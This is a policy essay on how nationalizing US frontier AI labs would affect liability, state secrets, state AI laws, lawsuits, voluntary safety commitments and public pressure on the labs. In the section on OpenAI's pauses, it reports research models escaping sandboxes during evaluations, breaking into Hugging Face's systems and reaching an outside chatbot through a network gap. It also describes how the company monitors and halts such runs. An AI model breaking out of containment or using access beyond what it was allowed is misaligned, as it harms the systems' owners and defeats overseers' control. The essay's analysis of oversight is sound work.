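A state project might hire existing labs to do the work, as the government hired Dow and Rockwell to run Rocky Flats. Injured people could then sue the labs, but they would face the government contractor defense.

The Supreme Court created this defense in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective, since it opened outward and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

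- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The Court reasoned that choosing a design is a discretionary function. If suppliers had to pay for the military's choices, they would raise their prices, and the government would end up paying anyway.

The defense fits AI awkwardly because nobody can write precise specifications for everything a large model will do, as an engineer can for a hatch. A lab that sold the Pentagon its ordinary commercial model would probably fail the first condition. A lab that trained a model to officials' instructions, using tests they had approved, would have a better chance. The third condition gives a company a reason to report dangers it already knows about, but no reason to look for others.

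Indemnities also protect contractors. Victims can still sue and win, but the government promises to pay. The best-known example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because companies wouldn't build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Owners of commercial reactors must now buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is the limit of the companies' liability. The Energy Department pays claims against its own nuclear contractors, even if they were grossly negligent.

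Neighbors of Rocky Flats sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990 over plutonium contamination. The companies settled in 2016 for $375 million, and the Energy Department covered the cost. The settlement compensated thousands of property owners, but the prospect of a lawsuit can't have worried the plant's managers much. Congress did put such contractors' own money at risk in 1988, when it authorized fines for breaking nuclear safety rules.

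A lab could receive similar protection well before a takeover. A 1958 law lets the Pentagon indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, shields anyone who obeys an order under it from liability for the resulting damages. A lab that removed a safeguard to comply with such an order would rely on that clause, though courts have not settled how far it extends.

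Even when the government loses a case, the responsible agency usually bears little of the cost, because most awards come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account, rather than the agency's budget. A company's managers see a large verdict in their accounts and share price, while a government project director might see no financial effect.

### United States v. Reynolds

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court if revealing it would endanger national security. Without that evidence, many plaintiffs can't prove their case. Judges sometimes dismiss a case because the defendant couldn't defend against it without revealing secrets.

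In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. Their widows sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act and asked for the official accident report. The Air Force refused to give it to them or to show it to the judge in private, so the judge treated negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000.

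The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in 1953. It held that a judge must decide whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, but should not always insist on seeing the document first. None of the justices had read the report. The government had offered to let the surviving crew members testify, and the Court thought the widows should have accepted. The widows later settled for $170,000.

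The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and one engineer's daughter found a copy in 2000. It described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew, and a failure to install heat shields that Air Force orders required. Nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape. The report contained almost nothing about the secret equipment.

The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2005 because officials might honestly have feared revealing details of the B-29 itself. But under *Reynolds*, officials hiding their own negligence can make the same secrecy claim as officials who are overcautious about secrets, and a court may never learn which it is dealing with.

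The state secrets privilege would be especially useful to a state AI project, because most of the evidence about an accident would be test results, training records and internal warnings. It can also protect a private company. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit accusing a Boeing subsidiary of arranging flights for the CIA's secret detention program, after the government intervened to claim the privilege.

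### State laws and a federal project

Most American laws written specifically for frontier AI come from the states, and they would lose much of their force if the federal government ran the labs. The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars states from regulating the federal government directly, or discriminating against it or its contractors, unless Congress clearly consents.

*United States v. Washington* (2022) shows how strictly courts apply this rule. The federal government made plutonium for decades at Hanford, in Washington State, and contractors are still cleaning up the site. In 2018 the state made it easier for these contractors' employees to claim compensation by presuming that their work had caused certain cancers and other illnesses unless the employer proved otherwise.

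Congress had consented to state compensation laws on federal land. But Washington's law applied only to people working for the federal government at Hanford, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck it down. The justices held that Congress had agreed only to laws that treat the federal government the same as other employers. By then, Washington had replaced the law with one that also covered other employers who handle radioactive waste.

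California's SB 53 applies to every large frontier developer, so it doesn't discriminate in this way. Developers must publish their safety frameworks, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

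Neither state could enforce these duties against a project run by federal employees, because that would be direct regulation of the federal government. It is less clear whether they could if a company ran the project under contract. Neutral state laws often apply to federal contractors, but not when they would let a state control a federal operation. A federal appeals court used that reasoning in 2022 to stop California from closing private immigration detention centers. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so federal officials could avoid parts of it by writing conflicting terms into the contract.

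Congress could consent to these laws, as it has for pollution. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio couldn't fine the Energy Department for past violations of hazardous waste law at a uranium plant. Congress changed the law within six months so that states could impose such fines. Congress might be less willing to let California inspect a secret military project, but it could at least require the project to meet the same reporting deadlines at the federal level.

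### Lawsuits against the labs

Labs that remain private face a growing number of lawsuits, and some early rulings have gone against them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss a case against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with a chatbot. Conway said the companies had failed to explain why a language model's words count as speech protected by the Constitution (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*).

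Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Conway also treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. That makes it easier to sue, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product. The case settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Legal Newsline reported that the parties released few of the terms.

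OpenAI faces the most cases. A California court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs accuse the company of rushing ChatGPT to market without testing how its flattery affected vulnerable people. In April a federal judge allowed another case to continue, this one over a man who killed his mother, but he decided only that it need not wait for a similar case in state court, Courthouse News reports. OpenAI contests such claims. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

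Judges can act much faster when they only have to issue an order. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026 because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

Lawsuits have probably changed some products. OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, a week after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued it. Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations that November. Both companies were also facing angry legislators and bad publicity, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

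State governments have begun to ask courts to restrict frontier development itself. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states sued on October 14, and Texas filed a tenth suit, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Most of the claims concern children and misleading statements about safety, but Iowa included a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida wants a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*.

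The broadest case began on November 12, 2026, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits accuse the companies of unfair business practices that create a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or comfort (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Their evidence includes statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

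The nonprofits face serious obstacles. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, and a judge may hesitate to halt an entire industry while Congress is considering its own rules. The nonprofits can still try while the labs are private, but the California law wouldn't apply to the same labs if the federal government owned them.

Nothing so far shows that a court has slowed a frontier training run. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI responded to Florida's request by saying it had paused training its most capable models. But OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the pause had started on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. That was about a week before news of Florida's request.

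### Why damages deter catastrophe poorly

Damages work best when the harm is modest and easy to trace to one company, and a catastrophe might be neither. If a terrorist used an AI system to help make a virus, the victims would have to show which model he had used, that he couldn't have managed without it, that the lab should have foreseen the attack, and that reasonable care would have prevented it. The evidence might be lost, and in the worst cases the victims might be dead and the courts no longer functioning.

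A company also can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $200 billion can delay a release for six months at a cost of $4 billion.

- **A large accident.** The accident would cause $100 billion in damage, and waiting would reduce its probability from 10% to 5%. The lab avoids an average loss of 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion, so it waits.
- **A catastrophe.** The catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in damage, and waiting would reduce its probability from 2% to 1%. The delay is worth $100 billion to society. But the lab can lose only its own $200 billion, so the delay saves it an average of $2 billion, and it releases the model.

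If victims of the catastrophe had only an even chance of proving their case, the threat of damages would be worth only $1 billion to the lab. In this example, the lab is more careful about the smaller accident, even though waiting does twenty times as much good when the risk is a catastrophe. A startup with fewer assets would have even less to lose.

To strengthen liability, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk they took while they can still afford to. Legislators could also require labs to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the labs. Courts could not award punitive damages against a government project unless Congress changed the Federal Tort Claims Act.

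The Treasury can pay far more than any lab, so victims of a very large accident might receive more under a state project if Congress chose to compensate them, although the director who decided against a delay still wouldn't pay.

Consolidation would remove the threat of damages, which is a fairly effective restraint on ordinary harms, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, but a weak one on catastrophe. Safety advocates who care mainly about catastrophe shouldn't give this loss much weight. They may have more reason to worry about losing court orders, because a judge can issue one before the harm happens, and its effect doesn't depend on how much money the lab has.

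### Court orders against a state project

Since 1976, federal law has waived sovereign immunity in lawsuits that ask a court to stop unlawful federal action and don't seek money. Anthropic's partial victory over the Pentagon shows that judges sometimes grant such requests even when the dispute concerns military AI.

Outsiders would find it harder to stop a dangerous training run. They would have to identify a law that the project was breaking and show that the project threatened them with a concrete injury. They would also need to challenge a final decision, and a court might not count the start of a training run as one. Judges also tend to defer to the military on questions of risk. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted two restrictions that lower courts had imposed to protect whales from Navy sonar exercises, because it thought the Navy's need for realistic training clearly outweighed the possible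 harm.

Congress could design a project that people can sue. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that produces electricity, is exempt from the Federal Tort Claims Act, and its charter allows lawsuits against it. In 2019 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the Act's discretionary-function exception didn't protect it from a suit by a man whom a power line had injured and whose friend it had killed. But the Court left room for immunity when such a corporation does something governmental instead of commercial. An AI project that sold services to businesses could count as commercial, as an electric company does, but one that built weapons would not.

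Congress has also removed the government's discretionary-function immunity for claims by particular victims. For more than 30 years, people at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base in North Carolina, drank contaminated water. A 2022 law let them sue and barred the government from claiming that immunity (U.S. Code, 2023). The law passed 35 years after the last contaminated well closed. A similar clause could influence a state AI project's decisions only if it were in the project's charter from the start.

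Such a charter could set specific testing duties and let outsiders sue to enforce them. It could also let judges examine secret evidence in private, as they already do in espionage trials. These provisions would expose a state project to court orders that no private lab faces today, because federal law doesn't require labs to test their models. The provisions would be weakest in a crisis with China, when a judge would have to overrule officials who said that stopping a training run would endanger the country.

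## Voluntary commitments and public pressure

No federal law requires a frontier lab to stop training a dangerous model. The labs' statements about stopping are mostly voluntary commitments, which are public promises to test, limit or pause their work under stated conditions. Opponents of consolidation argue that a state project would inherit none of these promises and would face few of the pressures that give labs a reason to keep them.

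A full state project would inherit none of the labs' voluntary commitments, because its director could write new rules on the first day. Under Senator Sanders's bill, though, Anthropic would still be a company, and its policies would stay in force until its directors changed them. Directors can already change them, so the value of a promise depends on who would make trouble for the lab if it broke it.

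### How a safety framework works

A lab usually puts its main promises in a safety framework, a document that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the lab will do when a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and compares the results with two thresholds:

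- **High.** OpenAI will not release the model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.
- **Critical.** OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while it develops the model, even if it never plans to release it.

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. Senior executives can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

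In 2026 an OpenAI model reached the Critical threshold for the first time. On August 7 the company decided that Astra, then in development, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Ten days later Astra was on the market. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that so many customers were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

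The framework made OpenAI add safeguards, but it didn't keep a model with critical abilities off the market for long. That may have been the right outcome if the safeguards worked. Outsiders can't easily judge, because OpenAI set the thresholds, ran the tests and decided which safeguards were enough.

Lawmakers have started to build on these documents. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as examples. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a company can still rewrite its framework.

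### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic rewrote its framework on February 24, 2026, the same day Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful military uses of Claude. In the new text, Anthropic cites competitors, not the Pentagon, as the reason for the change.

According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its original 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) replaces that promise with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other recommends measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

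The two lists differ most for AI that could do the work of a large team of top researchers. The industry list calls for a strong argument that even a powerful state couldn't steal the model's weights and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. In its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development and published reports on the results, but it doesn't promise to stop if this work fails.

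Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The racing model uses the same logic, although Anthropic admits that the situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

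Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. And if all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments for their own models, it will wait until its protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is the situation safety advocates fear most.

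Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong argued over whether the earlier pledge had ever been unilateral. Anthropic's own text largely settles that question, because it describes the old commitments as applying "without regard to" what other developers did.

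In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must get an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important details. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that competitors already create, its board and a separate trust must approve the decision. But these promises are easy to revise. The changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more updates in less than five months.

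This history weakens the case against consolidation, because a takeover can't end a promise that the lab has already dropped. Anthropic also blames competition, which is the problem a merger is supposed to solve. But its preferred remedy is regulation in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### OpenAI's pauses

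OpenAI twice held back training in 2026, though no law required it. In July, one of its research models escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, a considerable amount for a company short of chips.

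The second pause followed a smaller escape on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's disclosures, says that the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If that rule applied to this alert, the company missed its target by a wide margin.

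OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI explained that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies have long written them. Because a safety case lists its assumptions, engineers know when an accident has disproved one.

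OpenAI was therefore already using some kind of safety case before the pause, but it expanded the idea afterward. On September 28, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so its current documents fall short of those in aviation. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described how OpenAI handles models at each stage. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. Frontier training now takes place offline, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

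OpenAI's September pause is some of the best evidence for keeping the labs private, because the company stopped training even though the president was against slowing down. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Trump didn't order OpenAI to resume, and he might have accepted a short stop for repairs in a government lab too. But Altman could pause without Trump's approval, or even his indifference, and the director of a state project would have needed at least one of them.

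Both pauses were short, and each began only after an escape. After the first pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but that "neither is stopping". OpenAI's experience casts some doubt on Anthropic's reasoning, since OpenAI stopped alone and stayed among the leading labs. But a lab can probably pause for two weeks without falling behind, and nobody has tried a unilateral pause of six months.

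### Who can hold a lab to its word

Customers can react within days. After OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026, many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the surveillance of Americans. But customers mostly react to news about products and contracts, and they can't respond to training runs they don't know about.

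Investors are a less reliable source of pressure for safety. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for its stock offering, while also describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder. Supporters of consolidation can fairly say that a state project would not face pressure from shareholders.

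Employees know far more than customers or investors and are hard for labs to replace. On September 28, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. The head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). But the next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

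Employees don't always push for caution either. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board's job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, but the staff, many of whom were about to sell valuable shares, forced it to back down.

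Competition between labs gives employees more influence, because researchers who are unhappy with one lab can join another or start their own, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. If a single project absorbed every American lab, researchers could still resign, and losing scarce experts would hurt the project. But they would have no competing American lab to join, so threatening to leave would give them less influence.

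Rival labs can also make promises to one another. Siddiqui reported that in September Altman told his staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs. The leading companies have also signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. Such promises could solve the problem Anthropic described if each company could check that the others were keeping theirs.

### Petitions and campaigns

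The power of employees can change a lot, as it has at Google. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025.

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They argued that the company couldn't know how the military used its models on secret networks. Within days, Google reportedly signed an agreement that let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The letter had fewer signatures than the one in 2018, and by then Google's competitors had made similar deals. Google had also fired dozens of workers in 2024 after protests over a contract with Israel.

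Staff on a state project have also petitioned their superiors. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated surrender terms. The petition went up the chain of command, but Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Army kept it classified for years. Both the 1945 and the 2026 petitions failed, but the Google employees could at least publish theirs and try to win over customers and Congress.

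The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring achieved more. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. Former employees, legal scholars, Nobel laureates and dozens of California charities urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

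When the attorneys general allowed a revised plan that October, they attached safety conditions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. The committee now also oversees decisions on moving models from research to staff use to public release. The public can't see how hard the committee pushes OpenAI, but the campaign created a power to halt releases that the company's executives can't simply remove.

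This campaign worked because outside officials had legal authority over the company. Charities must use their assets for their stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that rule. They would have no similar authority over a federal project, so the same letter would have gone to the officials running it.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers point to its decision in February to drop its pause commitments. The organizers say more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do.

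The statement came shortly before Anthropic's planned stock offering, when a company cares a great deal about its reputation. It is too recent to have had a clear effect. It also illustrates a problem with punishing broken promises, because a company that made none is a less tempting target. xAI has an F in the Future of Life Institute's index and Anthropic has the best grade, yet Anthropic is the one facing a public campaign over its safety pledges. If other labs conclude that ambitious promises only bring trouble, they will make vaguer ones.

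### The White House Accord

The federal government has also put pressure on AI companies. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and eight more that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). President Trump used the same method on September 29, 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI).

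Basu describes the accord as a one-page document setting out "four layers of controls and auditing". Outside evaluators would check each company's work, and independent members of its board would oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei said it was only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

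The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to these deadlines:

- **December 31, 2026.** Each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an outside auditor and announces a timetable for technical controls.
- **January 31, 2027.** Each company has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

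*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies have promised to hire auditors by a certain date, but that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The audits' usefulness will also depend heavily on what the auditors are allowed to see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety at OpenAI, but that the pilot program appeared much more restrictive.

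The accord is still evidence that officials can influence the labs without owning them. Within about two months, officials got six competitors to accept the same deadlines, which reduces each company's fear of being the only one to spend time on safety. If the government owned the labs, officials would be setting deadlines for themselves.

But the task force behind the deadlines is an odd choice of safety regulator. The director of national intelligence leads it, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, handled the Anthropic dispute for the Pentagon. A lab that must satisfy these officials may find it hard to separate requests about safety from requests about military access.

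### Elections, statutes and budgets

Supporters of state control reply that a government faces stronger pressures than any company. Voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse to pay for a project, and a statute remains in force until Congress repeals it. Anthropic could drop its pause commitment through its own procedures for changing policy, but a president would need both houses of Congress to remove a similar duty from a state project's charter.

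Nuclear testing shows that a statute can restrain even a weapons program. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American nuclear tests and strict limits on any that followed. President George H. W. Bush disliked the restrictions but signed the bill that contained them. The United States then went more than 30 years without a nuclear test explosion, far longer than any voluntary commitment by an AI lab has lasted. However, Congress acted when the pressure to compete was unusually low, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had stopped testing.

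Congress sometimes acts faster. In November 2002 the press drew attention to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program that aimed to search huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. Congress restricted the program within three months and ended its funding the following September. Yet some of the research continued at the National Security Agency under new names and with a classified budget.

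Legislators can learn about secret programs without being able to do much about them. Members of the intelligence committees knew for years that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Senator Ron Wyden objected but could only hint at the problem in public. Congress ended the program in 2015, two years after the contractor Edward Snowden revealed it. Even control of the budget is weak when few members know what they are funding, as with the Manhattan Project, whose purpose only a handful of them knew.

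| Source of pressure | Usual speed | What they know | Reach into secret work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Days to months | A lot about their own projects | Good, but they may not tell outsiders |
| Customers | Days to weeks | Mostly released products and news | None |
| Investors | Weeks to months | Finances and disclosed risks | Very little |
| State attorneys general | Months | What they can demand from a company | Little in a federal project |
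| Congress | Months to years | Hearings, investigators and a small expert staff | Some members, who can't tell voters |
| Voters | Two to four years | What the press and candidates tell them | None |

Customers, investors and state attorneys general would lose most of their influence after consolidation, and employees would lose some of theirs. These groups often act faster than Congress, which matters if the most dangerous period lasts only a year or two. But they have never produced a general halt of more than about two weeks at a frontier lab, so their influence is of limited value to a safety advocate who thinks the world will need a much longer pause.

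Congress can pass a binding law without taking over the labs, though. It could require private labs to keep the kind of promise that Anthropic dropped, and customers, employees and attorneys general could still pressure them. Such a law would also partly address Anthropic's objection that it can't pause alone, because its American competitors would be bound too.

Congress could put the same duty in a state project's charter. The project would have less excuse than Anthropic for breaching that duty, since no American competitor could overtake it. But the president would be responsible for enforcing the law against his own project. If he cited Chinese progress as a reason to keep training, Congress might have to cut off the project's funding to make him stop.

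## The state's competence to run a frontier lab

A law that sets out when a state project must stop is only useful if the people running the project can recognize the danger. Running a frontier lab safely takes at least four abilities: building the models, judging how dangerous they are, following safety rules, and protecting the weights from theft. The American government is probably much better at some of these than at others, so opponents of consolidation oversimplify when they say, as they often do, that governments are bad at technology.

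For safety advocates, which skills the state has matters more than how competent it is overall. If officials couldn't build good models, a state project would waste a lot of money, but it would also slow AI down. If they built excellent models but misjudged the risks or let somebody steal the weights, the project could be more dangerous than the labs it replaced.

### Building the models

The US government isn't known to have trained a frontier model, so a state project would need the people who have. The government could seize a lab's computers and weights, but not what the staff know. The blogger jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for a few years, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that this knowledge matters most. There is no recipe for a leading model. Researchers choose settings for huge training runs partly by instinct, and a handful of people remember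 why earlier runs failed.

In jhallard's imagined takeover, the government forces a lab to retrain a model so that it stops refusing military requests. The staff obey, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people leave within a month, and managers spend their time reorganizing teams. Investors become nervous, so the government guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances then divide the staff into groups that can't talk freely to each other, and the lab has fallen behind by the time the government controls it.

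This is a thought experiment, but some evidence supports part of it. Meta offered researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet it still had not caught up with the leaders when jhallard wrote in early 2026. Hiring brilliant individuals evidently doesn't recreate a successful team. The Cairo Review makes a similar point about China, where a nationalized lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

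But the scenario describes one lab under pressure while its rivals stay free to hire its staff. If the government took over every American lab at once, unhappy researchers could leave only by moving abroad, changing fields or retiring. Some would, because a surprising share of the core researchers are, according to jhallard, already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Most would probably stay for a while.

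The biggest concern for safety advocates is that senior alignment researchers may leave first. jhallard expects this because they have strong convictions and enough money to act on them. The project would then lose its ability to control AI faster than its ability to build it. The opposite could happen if officials took over to slow AI development, since safety researchers might then stay.

Pay is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a state project could hire a company or university to run the lab. The government does this at Los Alamos, whose scientists are not civil servants and so are not on the federal pay scale. Congress would still have to approve the money, and voters might object to a government scientist earning $20 million a year.

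### Judging how dangerous a model is

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is the main civilian body that evaluates frontier models for the government. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts CAISI's share of NIST's $1.85 billion appropriation at $10 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates CAISI's budget at about $15 million by also counting part of a federal technology loan.

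The think tank IFP estimates the center's costs using a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. Special rules allow higher pay for senior scientists. With overhead, each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for at most 42 people and leave almost nothing for computers.

The labs have far more money than the center. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round this year. One of the pay packages jhallard describes could exceed the center's annual appropriation.

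This weakness is largely a political choice. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the equivalent British institute has about eight times the center's annual allocation. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing AI as Britain does. The center would need about $84 million to do everything the administration's own AI plan assigns to it, but the White House has requested $27 million for 2027. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

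Congress could fix the budget in a year, but the center's leadership is also unstable. After the White House removed Collin Burns, his successor resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News said some critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring more money.

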